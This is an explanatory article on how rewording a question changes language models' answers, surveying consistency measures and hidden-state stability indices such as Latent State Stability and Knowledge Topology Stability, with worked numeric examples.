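# Internal stability under paraphrase and the robustness of language models

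## What paraphrasing does to a model's answers, and why researchers look inside

A language model is a program that continues text. People mostly use one by asking it questions, and the same question can be worded in many ways. For example, a grade-school problem might read, "A notebook costs $5. Ana buys three. How much does she pay?" Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" produces a paraphrase, a rewording that keeps both the meaning and the correct answer. Anyone who can solve one version can solve the other. A language model will nearly always solve both, but on harder questions it sometimes gets one wording right and the other wrong.

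When a paraphrase changes a model's answer, it can be hard to tell why. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, compare the problem to testing a child on addition with a word problem built around 7 + 7. A child who answers wrongly may have trouble with the sum or with the sentences around it. If the child solves the same sum when it is worded differently, the trouble is probably with the reading. A language model may also have been close to a tie between two answers, so that the new wording was enough to change which one it gave. Researchers can check for this in an open model because they can read every number it computes on the way to its answer.

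### From words to hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "$5" might become a dollar sign and a 5, while "5 dollars" becomes a 5 and the word "dollars". The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts every vector slightly, using the vectors of earlier tokens, so partway up the stack the vector for "three" can carry information about notebooks and their price. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

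Only the last of these touches the output directly. From the final layer's hidden state at the final token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. If "15" scores highest, the model writes 15, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. (Models can also pick at random among high-scoring tokens. Most studies of paraphrasing switch that off, so that a changed answer has to come from the changed wording.)

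Two wordings of the same question contain different tokens, so their hidden states differ from the start, which is not a defect in itself. The answer changes only if some difference persists through all the model's layers and alters which token has the highest probability.

### Consistency and accuracy

Behavioural consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to different wordings of one question. It concerns only outputs, and a model can be highly consistent but useless. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of every question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (+0.79).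 Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, as would happen if they all picked the same option number every time.

So a useful measure has to keep consistency and accuracy apart while showing how they constrain each other. The one from Srikanth and colleagues is a good starting point. Their paraphrastic consistency, P_C, is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. Write θ for the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right. Then, averaging over problems (E stands for the average),

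P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2·E[θ(1 − θ)].

A test with one wording per problem cannot show whether a model's errors depend on phrasing. Suppose two models both score 80 percent on such a test. The first is right on every wording of eight problems in ten and wrong on every wording of the other two, so its P_C is 1 and none of its errors depend on phrasing. The second is right on 80 percent of the wordings of each problem, so its P_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest possible at that accuracy, and all of its errors depend on phrasing.

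The variance in correctness within one problem is θ(1 − θ). Dividing its average across problems by the total variance, A(1 − A) for a model of accuracy A, gives the share of variance that comes from phrasing. Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense problems. In one set of these, the model must judge whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. RoBERTa, a 2019 model that they trained further for the task, reached 84.6 percent accuracy and a P_C of 90.1 percent on that set, so phrasing accounts for about 38 percent of the variance in whether it was right. GPT-3 Curie had a similar P_C on the same set, but its accuracy was close to chance.

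### How often answers change now

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent count for single questions. They tested 13 models on two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, around eight per question on GSM8K, and two automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. Their mismatch rate is the percentage of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the wordings.

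| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 16.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15.0 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 21.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15.7 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 12.1 |

Average accuracy barely reflects these changes. Qwen-3 1.7B scores 16.9 percent on TruthfulQA whether one grades the original wording or the majority across wordings, yet the two grades differ on 23.1 percent of questions. The factual benchmarks have three grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted), so a wrong answer to one wording and no attempt at another count as a mismatch. The study's flip rates imply that about half of the mismatches are of this kind. In the rest, the model gains a correct answer on a little under 6 percent of questions and loses one on about as many, so the changes cancel out in the average.

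The same cancelling also occurs outside trivia and arithmetic. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that, in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, 8 to 23 percent of items changed answer under paraphrase, with no detectable change in accuracy for any system.

None of the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested is at the frontier today. The stability of newer models depends a great deal on the task. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 points or nothing and a sure payment of 5 to 15 points, and recorded the payment at which each model switched from one to the other. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its information the same. With the most variable fifth of the rewrites excluded, the switching point of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move,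 that of Gemini 3.8 Flash moved by 0.004 points, and that of Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.86. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its table reports variation, so the higher number means less stability.) Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the steady models compute the gamble's expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. That seems plausible for a gamble this simple. But the result is weak evidence about questions with no such shortcut, and because the task has no right answer, it doesn't test whether paraphrasing causes errors.

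In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) made a task with right answers harder until performance fell. The model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and says whether one person is in front of another. A second version turns statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles the list. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was right on both versions or wrong on both in 99.4 percent of pairs, for lists of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people this fell to 67 percent, with accuracy of 94 percent on the first version and 65 percent on the second. The longest test also presented the items differently, so length may not be the whole cause. Still, the model was sensitive to paraphrase once the problem was hard enough.

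With the smaller GPT-5-mini, changes in correctness between the two versions again largely cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 70 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. Its answers were both right or both wrong in 67 percent of pairs, and only one was right in the remaining third. If correctness on the two versions were independent, they would match in 59 percent of pairs.

Paraphrase is one kind of meaning-preserving perturbation, which is any change to a prompt that should leave the answer the same. Other kinds include typos, new formats and reordered answer options. These changes affect models very differently. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models gave their most common answer to factual questions 94 percent of the time when the instruction was reworded, but only 49 percent of the time when the answer options were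 reordered. A figure for "prompt sensitivity" that pools the two is therefore close to meaningless.

### How much of it is the grading

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored, not from the model itself. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format around a question but not the question itself. One common automatic scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model instead judged whether the written answers matched the answer key, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation.

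Their case is strong for average scores, but their own human grading still shows considerable instability on individual questions. Across six benchmarks, only 73 percent of questions kept the same grade under all 12 templates, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52 percent did. The rest were right under some templates and wrong under others. A judge's grades can also depend on wording, since the judge is itself a language model with a prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures this dependence, has to assume that its paired instructions call for the same judgement. Where they do not, a judge that answers both correctly will look unstable.

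Faulty paraphrases do the same damage to studies of models. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o reword true mathematical theorems and asked models whether each statement was true. They audited 15 rewordings in one category and found that 7 were wrong, because GPT-4o had put "if and only if" into theorems that hold in only one direction. Models that correctly answered "false" were marked wrong. The same audit found 4 faulty groups among 129 in a published benchmark, and removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to last among four models.

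After removing the faulty items, Thomas and Thomas looked at the 43 theorems that every model in their panel judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 misjudged at least one sound rewording for 4.7 percent of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9 percent. Randomness explains little of this, because nearly all of Haiku's flips recurred when they sampled each answer eight times. On the slightly larger set of theorems that Haiku itself got right, recurring flips made up 35.4 of the 37.5 percentage points.

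The objection also applies to the most striking result in Faghih and colleagues' study, that GPT-4.1 answers 94.0 percent of GSM8K problems correctly in the original wording but only 70.0 percent correctly in every wording. Human checkers agreed with the automatic checks on only 92.4 percent of GSM8K paraphrases. If the rest are real faults and are randomly distributed, about half of the problems would contain at least one faulty paraphrase, which is enough to fail the "every wording" test. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter filter and report that the gap remains substantial. The mismatch rate is a safer measure because a single bad paraphrase rarely changes a majority. Under the stricter filter, it fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and barely changed for LLaMA-3 8B (13.7 to 13.1 percent). This suggests that bad paraphrasing accounted for perhaps a third of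 an already small effect for strong models on easy arithmetic, while the effect for weak models looks real.

### Reasons to look inside

All of these measures detect a failure only once it appears in an answer. Hidden states change gradually, so monitoring them might reveal a problem earlier, while every answer is still right. Unlike P_C, this would also not need an answer key. However, it would have to outperform the simpler method of asking the question in several wordings and counting how often the answers agree.

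Hidden states might also distinguish robust correct answers from lucky ones. GPT-4.1 may solve one problem in any phrasing and another only in its original wording, but both count as correct on a test that uses only the original wording. If the model is nearly tied between answers on the second problem, or if its hidden states vary widely across wordings, the difference should be detectable inside the model.

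Researchers also look inside a model to explain why paraphrasing changes its answers. Jiang and Zhai note that paired answers cannot show whether the model misrepresented the problem or represented it correctly and then reasoned badly. Faghih and colleagues suggest that equivalent questions may land in different regions of the model's internal space and so lead it to an answer by different paths. They did not test this, and outputs alone could not have settled it. With access to the hidden states, researchers can follow two wordings of a problem like Ana's notebooks layer by layer and see where the model begins to process them differently.

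Researchers have begun to summarise the variation in a model's hidden states as a stability index, a single score meant to measure internal stability, which is high when the states for different wordings of a question stay close together. They hypothesise that low internal variability means robust behaviour, so if a model's hidden states barely change when a question is reworded, its answer should stay the same and be more trustworthy. The claim about trustworthiness is bolder, since a model can also be consistently wrong.

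## How the spread of internal states becomes a stability index

A stability index is a single number that summarizes how much a model's hidden states vary across several paraphrases of one question. To compute it, a researcher has to decide which rewordings qualify as paraphrases, which hidden state represents the question, how to measure the spread, and what to compare the spread with. Some of these choices are enough to change which models are rated as stable.

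The idea predates today's chatbots. It comes from work on encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and return a vector for each word instead of continuing the text. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, averaged BERT's word vectors over each phrase in 25,736 pairs. The similarity of the averages tracked people's ratings of how close the phrases were in meaning, but only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for phrases of four to six words and 0.31 over all lengths. Even the same word could get quite different vectors. For "action" in "plans of action for the implementation" and in "action plan for the implementation", the cosine similarity was only 0.28, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The further a word moved within the phrase, the more its vector tended to change.

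### Collecting the hidden states

Each paraphrase must have the same correct answer as the original, which is hard to verify automatically. A common check uses an embedding model to turn each wording into a vector and accepts the pair if the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 for its reworded instructions. Its three human annotators rated the equivalence of the pairs at 76 out of 100.

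The human check matters more. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that closeness between embeddings does not establish that a rewording preserves the task. An automatic filter also removes the rewordings with the most distant embeddings, which probably also move a model's hidden states furthest, so every model will look more stable than it is. Undetected faults, like GPT-4o's stray "if and only if", make a good model look less stable than it is, because its hidden states ought to move when the meaning changes.

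The researcher then chooses a token, often the last one in the question, just before the answer starts, or combines several. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried both approaches in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, using DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on pairs such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". Averaging the last three tokens made paraphrases look more alike than keeping the three vectors in order, presumably because an average discards word order. The final token alone gave a similar pattern but a weaker signal. The choice of layer also matters, since paraphrases had little in common in the early layers of this model but were very similar in the central ones.

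### From scatter to a score

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the hidden states for n paraphrases of one question, all from the same layer, and let c be their average, or centroid. The spread S is the root-mean-square distance from the centroid:

S² = (1/n) Σₖ ‖hₖ − c‖²

In statistical terms, S² is the trace of the covariance matrix, which is just the sum of the variances of the separate coordinates.

Two coordinates are enough for an example. Suppose that three wordings of the problem about Ana's notebooks give the states (4, 0), (4, 2) and (7, 1). Their centroid is (5, 1) and the squared distances from it are 2, 2 and 4. So S² is 8/3, or about 2.67, and S is 1.63. The variances of the two coordinates are 2 and 0.67, which add up to the same 2.67. (If the three wordings are a random sample of all possible ones, dividing by n instead of n − 1 understates the true variance by a third on average. Indices built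 on a handful of paraphrases can't ignore this.)

Drift is measured from the original wording, so unlike spread, it depends on which wording came first. If the original has the state (4, 0), the other two have drifted by 2 and 3.16. If the original has the state (7, 1), the other two have both drifted by 3.16.

A spread of 1.63 has no meaning without a scale, and the scale varies greatly between layers of the same model. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged the hidden states of GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) for each of 1,000 common tokens. The mean distance of these averages from their common centre was 27 after the first layer and 115 after the last. A spread of 10 would be more than a third of that distance after the first layer but less than a tenth after the last.

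This is why an index needs the between-item distance, B, the typical distance between the hidden states of different questions at the same layer. Dividing S by B gives a ratio that researchers can compare across layers and models, and one more step turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

index = 1 / (1 + S/B)

With B = 5, the ratio for Ana's problem is 0.33 and the index is 0.75. An index of 1 means that all the wordings produce the same state, and an index of 0.5 means that the spread is as large as the distance between different questions. The final step never changes which of two questions ranks as more stable, so the ranking depends only on S and B. B depends on which other questions are in the set, so measuring it on one narrow topic will give a smaller B, and a lower index, than measuring it across many topics.

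### Why raw cosines mislead

Many studies skip B and report the average cosine similarity between states, which seems to come with its own scale:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. Among Ana's three states, (4, 0) and (4, 2) are the closest pair but have the lowest cosine, 0.89. The other two pairs have cosines of 0.99 and 0.95.

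If we add 100 to the first coordinate of every state, for this question and all others, no distance changes, so the spread is still 1.63 and the index is still 0.75. But the cosine of the first two states, now (104, 0) and (104, 2), is 0.9998. The shift also raises the cosine between states of different questions, so this high value isn't evidence of near-perfect stability. For example, the cosine between another question's state, originally at (5, 6), and the centroid of Ana's problem rises from 0.78 to 0.999.

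Real models behave much like the shifted example. Their hidden states share a large common component, so they point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2's last layer, Adler and colleagues found that the centre of their token averages was 379 units from the origin, while the averages were only 115 units from that centre. These distances imply a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 between unrelated tokens.

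Ethayarajh (2019) pointed out in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that if random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.99, then two uses of one word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair. Ethayarajh's remedy was to subtract the random-pair average from every score. Another is to centre the data by subtracting the average state from every state before computing cosines. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found the same problem in a different kind of stability score, which compares the results of separate training runs. They sorted hidden states of the small model Pythia-160m into clusters, whose centres had an average cosine of 0.362 with one another before centring and 0.002 after it.

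*IsoScore* (2021) shows that centring drives the average cosine of random pairs towards zero however the states are distributed, so a value near zero is no longer evidence that the states spread out evenly. Cosines between paraphrases remain informative because centring does not force them towards zero.

A few coordinates can also distort distances and cosines by themselves. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high cosine between arbitrary tokens to a small set of "rogue dimensions". Adler and colleagues flagged any coordinate that exceeded 15 times the median size at some layer, and by that criterion 53 of Qwen-3-14B's 5,120 coordinates are rogue. Centring removes a rogue coordinate that is constant, but one that varies by even a few percent can dominate Euclidean distances as well as cosines, and dividing by B does not fully correct for this.

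### Latent State Stability

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (October 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues put most of these precautions into two indices. Their test set has 76,766 versions of 4,411 questions. Of these questions, 2,592 ask for 21 kinds of fact, such as a person's native language, and 1,819 are mathematical problems. The versions include the original wording and four kinds of meaning-preserving perturbation: paraphrases, changes of format, added context and translations. Twenty people screened the versions for changes of meaning, but each worked on a separate subset, so it is hard to say how much they would have agreed.

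Latent State Stability (LSS) is a score for one question in one model. Shi and colleagues take the hidden state at the final token of the input and pass it through the J-Lens, a linear map from any given layer's states to the final layer's space. At each layer, they then average the states for all versions of question i under one kind of perturbation, t. This average is v(i, t), and the state for the original wording is v(i, 0).

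The next step removes whatever movement the questions have in common. Translation into French, for example, may push every question's state in the same direction, and this reveals nothing about any particular question. For each kind of perturbation, Shi and colleagues fit the map

Aₜ(v) = s·R·v + b

that brings the perturbed averages as close as possible to the originals, in the sense of least squares. Here s is a change of scale, R is a rotation or reflection, and b is a shift. They fit the map on other questions and only then apply it to the one they are scoring, which stops the map from hiding that question's own drift.

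They divide what remains by β, the median distance between the original-wording states of different questions in the same group:

d(i, t) = ‖Aₜ(v(i, t)) − v(i, 0)‖ / β

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to β to avoid division by zero.) Finally, they take the median of d over the kinds of perturbation and average it over the last quarter of the layers. The result is D(i), and the score is

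LSS(i) = 1 / (1 + D(i)).

Suppose that translating a question into French typically moves its state by (3, 4), but moves the state for Ana's problem by (4, 4). The raw drift for Ana's problem is 5.66, which gives a score of 0.47 if the between-item distance is 5. Alignment removes the typical shift, leaving a drift of (1, 0) and raising the score to 0.83.

The fitted maps removed between 93.2 and 95.8 percent of the squared drift, so nearly all of the movement was common to all questions. This is the best argument for the procedure, because an index built from raw distances would mostly measure that common movement. The remainder still helps detect changed answers. When Shi and colleagues added it to a classifier that uses the model, the type of fact and the kind of perturbation to detect them, the AUROC (the probability that the classifier ranks a random changed answer above a random unchanged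 one) rose by 1.2 percentage points. When they aligned the states with a map from the wrong kind of perturbation, the gain was 0.1 points.

Averaging the versions first can hide drift. If two paraphrases move the state equally far in opposite directions, the average stays where it was and LSS shows no drift. Shi and colleagues looked for severe cases of this in two Qwen2.5 models and found them in fewer than 0.3 percent of observations, but milder masking is common. In the smaller model, 35 percent of the observations that ranked in the top tenth by their own deviation fell outside the top tenth when ranked by the deviation of the average.

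The median can hide drift as well. With four kinds of perturbation, it is the midpoint of the two middle values, so a question whose state changes sharply only under translation can still get a high score. LSS measures typical drift, so assessing the worst case requires a different measure.

On facts, nine of the 16 models that Shi and colleagues tested average below 0.5, which means that even after alignment their average drift exceeds β, the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. On mathematics every model scores higher, between 0.56 and 0.80, although every model gets fewer of the mathematical problems right. β is probably larger for mathematics, which may explain the higher scores. Two mathematical problems share few words, while two questions about native languages can be identical except for a name. If β does differ, the two sets of scores are not on the same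 scale, and a model's overall LSS, which averages them, is hard to interpret.

### Knowledge Topology Stability

Shi and colleagues' other index, Knowledge Topology Stability (KTS), measures whether the questions in a group keep their arrangement relative to one another. It compares two conditions at a time, such as the original wording and the paraphrases. Within each condition t, they subtract the group's average state mₜ from every state and compute a cosine distance for every pair of questions i and j:

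δₜ(i, j) = 1 − cos(v(i, t) − mₜ, v(j, t) − mₜ)

This produces one long list of distances per condition. KTS is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which depends only on the order of the distances, averaged over pairs of conditions and over the last quarter of the layers:

KTS = average of Spearman(δₜ, δₜ′)

Suppose a group has three questions, with pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1 in the original wording. If the paraphrased versions have distances of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.4, the order is the same and the rank correlation is 1. If they have distances of 0.9, 0.3 and 1.4, the two shortest distances swap places and the rank correlation falls to 0.5.

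Shifting, rotating or uniformly stretching the whole group does not change these rankings, so KTS requires no fitted map. Other researchers compare hidden states similarly. Acevedo and colleagues, for example, find each sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals and check how that neighbour ranks among the paraphrases.

KTS measures a group of questions, so it can't identify an individual fragile question. It also needs a lot of data. When two conditions had 50 questions in common, only 47 percent of the group-level estimates met Shi and colleagues' criterion for reliability. With 100, their usual minimum, 86 percent did, and with 200, all of them did.

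KTS varies much less between models than LSS does. Averaged over facts and mathematics, KTS ranges from 0.83 to 0.91 across the 16 models, while LSS ranges from 0.43 to 0.68. Groups of questions evidently keep most of their arrangement even in models where individual questions move a long way.

### Testing the indices

A good index should change more when a question's meaning changes than when only its wording does. Shi and colleagues tested this in three models by adding a short prefix to the question, rewording it, or replacing it with a question of similar length about a different subject, such as another person's native language. Replacing the question changed LSS by 0.44 to 0.47 and KTS by 0.25 to 0.32. The edits that preserved the meaning changed LSS by 0.12 to 0.27 and KTS by 0.03 to 0.11.

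The separation is clear, but the test is easy. A paraphrase normally keeps the person's name, while a question about a different person contains a different name, so an index that tracked only the name would pass.

Shi and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time and checked how well the new rankings matched the original ones. The table gives the rank correlations, first for models and then for questions (LSS) or groups of questions (KTS).

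| Change to the method | LSS: models | LSS: questions | KTS: models | KTS: groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation (LSS) or centring (KTS) | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| One yardstick (LSS) or one arrangement (KTS) for all groups | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Layers at 40–60% of depth | 0.14 | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Layers at 60–80% of depth | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Final layer only | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
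| Raw states, no J-Lens | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Reworded version as reference | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reformatted version as reference | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrases left out | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The ranking of models by LSS depends a good deal on how LSS is computed, and so does any claim that one model is internally more stable than another. Using raw states lowers the rank correlation with the standard ranking to 0.47, and omitting normalisation lowers it to 0.23. With 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 is hard to distinguish from no relationship. Rankings of questions within a model, which are the ones that matter for spotting an unreliable answer, change less, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. The choice of token is an exception. When Shi and colleagues pooled the whole question instead of using its final token, the correlation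 with their standard LSS ranking fell to between 0.16 and 0.56.

None of this shows which recipe is right, because a recipe could agree with the full method even if the full method measured nothing useful. But activation patching independently supports the choice of late layers. Shi and colleagues copied hidden states from one run of a model into another and found that late-layer states carried the most information about the specific answer.

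The bottom row of the table shows that leaving out the paraphrases changes almost nothing, and neither does leaving out any other single kind of perturbation (every correlation stays at 0.90 or above). Shi and colleagues fairly present this as robustness, but it also means that a high LSS is evidence of stability under a mixture of perturbations, and a result about LSS need not hold for paraphrases alone.

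### The word-overlap confound

Two wordings of a question usually share many words, and shared words alone produce similar hidden states. A small spread may therefore mean only that the paraphrases changed few words.

In *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022) compared how the encoder of an English–German translation model processed active sentences and their passive versions ("She took the book" and "The book was taken by her"). Many individual neurons had strongly correlated activity across the two. Much of the correlation remained when they replaced every word with a random one and kept only the sentence lengths. This part came from the signals that mark each word's position, and most of the rest came from shared vocabulary. Two active sentences with nothing else in common showed no strong correlation. They concluded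 that word choice and sentence length explained most of the similarity, so the similarity was weak evidence that the neurons represented meaning.

Does this still apply to modern language models? Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, set up a direct contest between words and meaning. Each test has an anchor sentence a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor x that shares many words with the anchor but means something else. For Ana's problem, a distractor could be "A notebook costs $5. Ana buys eight. How much does she pay?" A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

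dist(a, p) < min{dist(a, x), dist(p, x)}

If distances had nothing to do with meaning or wording, a layer would pass a third of the time.

Rizwan and colleagues applied the test at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Failures became less frequent in the later layers but never disappeared, and further training to follow instructions did not eliminate them. On sentences about facts, the final token did consistently worse than an average over all tokens. This is a concern for LSS, which uses the final token, although the J-Lens and the alignment step may change the result.

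They also tested embedding models, which researchers use to filter paraphrases. The models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but performed poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. An automatic filter is therefore most likely to miss errors that change the meaning but leave nearly every word in place.

Normalisation can correct for some of the overlap. When the questions in a group share a template and differ only in a name, as in many of Shi and colleagues' factual groups, the between-item distance already reflects pairs with many words in common, but for mathematical problems it doesn't. A stricter index would divide by the distance from each question to distractors like Rizwan and colleagues', in which changing one word or number changes the answer. It would be high only if rewording the whole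 question moved the hidden state less than a small change of meaning did.

### Spread across different questions

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, define "dispersion" as the average cosine distance between the final-layer states of many unrelated passages, whereas spread here is measured across paraphrases of the same text. Greater dispersion went with better performance. They sorted 100,000 passages by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and found that the passages models predicted well had more widely scattered states. They also assembled sets of 100 benchmark questions, varying the share a model had answered correctly from none to all. The sets with more correct answers had states that were further apart.

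This finding is consistent with the hypothesis behind stability indices, because dispersion across questions belongs in the denominator. A model that separates different questions widely while keeping paraphrases of each one together has a large B, a small S and a high index. But if accurate models have a larger B, their index will be higher even if paraphrases scatter their states as much as in weaker models. Readers cannot rule this out from the ratio alone, so studies should report the numerator and the denominator separately.

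In another result that bears on the numerator, Li and colleagues collected 500 clusters of 100 Wikipedia passages, where every passage in a cluster leads up to the same ten words, and followed a small Llama model through training. As its predictions improved, the clusters moved apart, but the states within each cluster also spread out. The passages in a cluster concern the same event or theme but are not paraphrases, so some of them differ in meaning, and a good model should register those differences. Still, a model can evidently get better at prediction without bringing the states for similar inputs closer together.

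These distances come from raw cosines. In Ana's example, removing the 100 from every first coordinate would sharply increase dispersion without moving any two states further apart. Part of the growth during training could therefore reflect a shrinking common component.

### Measures with similar names

Several other measures have names that are easy to confuse with these indices. "Semantic Stability", from *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026), is the share of paraphrases that receive the most common answer, averaged over questions, so it measures behavioural consistency. The Paraphrase Instability Score in *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) is an average distance from a centroid, much like S, but it is computed from a model's outputs, such as its positions on a political compass, rather than its hidden states.

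Readers are most likely to confuse this index with the "representational stability" of truth probes, which are small classifiers trained to tell from a hidden state whether a statement is true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies meaning-preserving perturbations to statements and examines whether probes can still separate the true ones from the false. The hidden states move, but the result depends on where they end up relative to the probe's boundary. A state can move far parallel to the boundary without changing the probe's classification, while even a tiny move across the boundary changes it.

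In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) train a probe on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, then relabel some fictional statements as true ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and train it again. They measure instability as the share of genuinely true statements that the first probe accepted and the new one rejects. The hidden states stay fixed and only the boundary between true and false shifts, so a model could do well on this test even if its hidden states scatter widely under paraphrase.

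## What theory says: when internal movement can change an answer

A truth probe sets a boundary in the space of hidden states, and a language model's final step sets similar boundaries between answers. Because that step is linear, a short calculation gives a distance that the hidden state can move in any direction without changing the answer.

### A guarantee for the final step

The model has an output vector uᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. The token's score is the dot product uᵢ·h, where h is the final layer's hidden state at the last token. (Most models rescale the state just before this step, and then h is the rescaled version.) Suppose that the answer is a single token, that token a has the highest score and that token b is the runner-up. If w is the difference u_a − u_b, the margin is

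m = u_a·h − u_b·h = w·h

A paraphrase that moves the state by Δ changes the margin to m + w·Δ, and b overtakes a if this is negative. A dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths, so w·Δ cannot be lower than −‖w‖‖Δ‖. Token a therefore stays ahead of b as long as

‖Δ‖ < m / ‖w‖

To rule out every answer flip, the drift has to pass this test against all the other tokens too, because the runner-up is not always the token that can win with the smallest move. If b trails by 1 and ‖w‖ is 0.5, the state has to move at least 2 before b can win. If another token trails by 1.5 but the difference between its output vector and a's has length 3, a move of 0.5 could be enough.

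The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose w = (0, 1) and the margin is 1, so the guarantee covers any drift shorter than 1. A drift of (3, 0) is three times that limit, yet w·Δ is 0 and the margin stays at 1. A drift of (0, −1.2) is shorter, but it lowers the margin to −0.2 and flips the answer. A drift of (0, 5) raises the margin to 6, which makes the answer safer.

Stability indices don't measure these differences. Suppose that two paraphrases of Ana's notebook problem move the state by (3, 0) and (−3, 0), while two paraphrases of a problem about Ben's pencils move it by (0, 1.2) and (0, −1.2). Suppose also that both problems have the w and the margin above, and that the between-item distance is 5. Ana's problem gets an index of 0.67 and Ben's gets 0.84, but only Ben's answer flips. An index can predict flips only to the extent that longer drifts tend to point towards a rival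 answer, or that questions with a larger spread tend to have smaller margins.

In a real model, drift in most directions does little to change the answer. If a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, a drift in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along w, so it would have to be dozens of times longer than the guarantee allows before one particular rival answer could win. Drifts caused by paraphrasing are not random, and we cannot determine from theory alone how much of their length lies along w.

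An edit meant to flip an answer can fail if it moves the hidden state in the wrong direction. The method in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) edits a hidden state step by step so that the model switches from one token to another. Its objective raises the target token's score and lowers that of the current top-scoring token. Raising only the target's score is less reliable, because the same edit may raise the top-scoring token's score even more.

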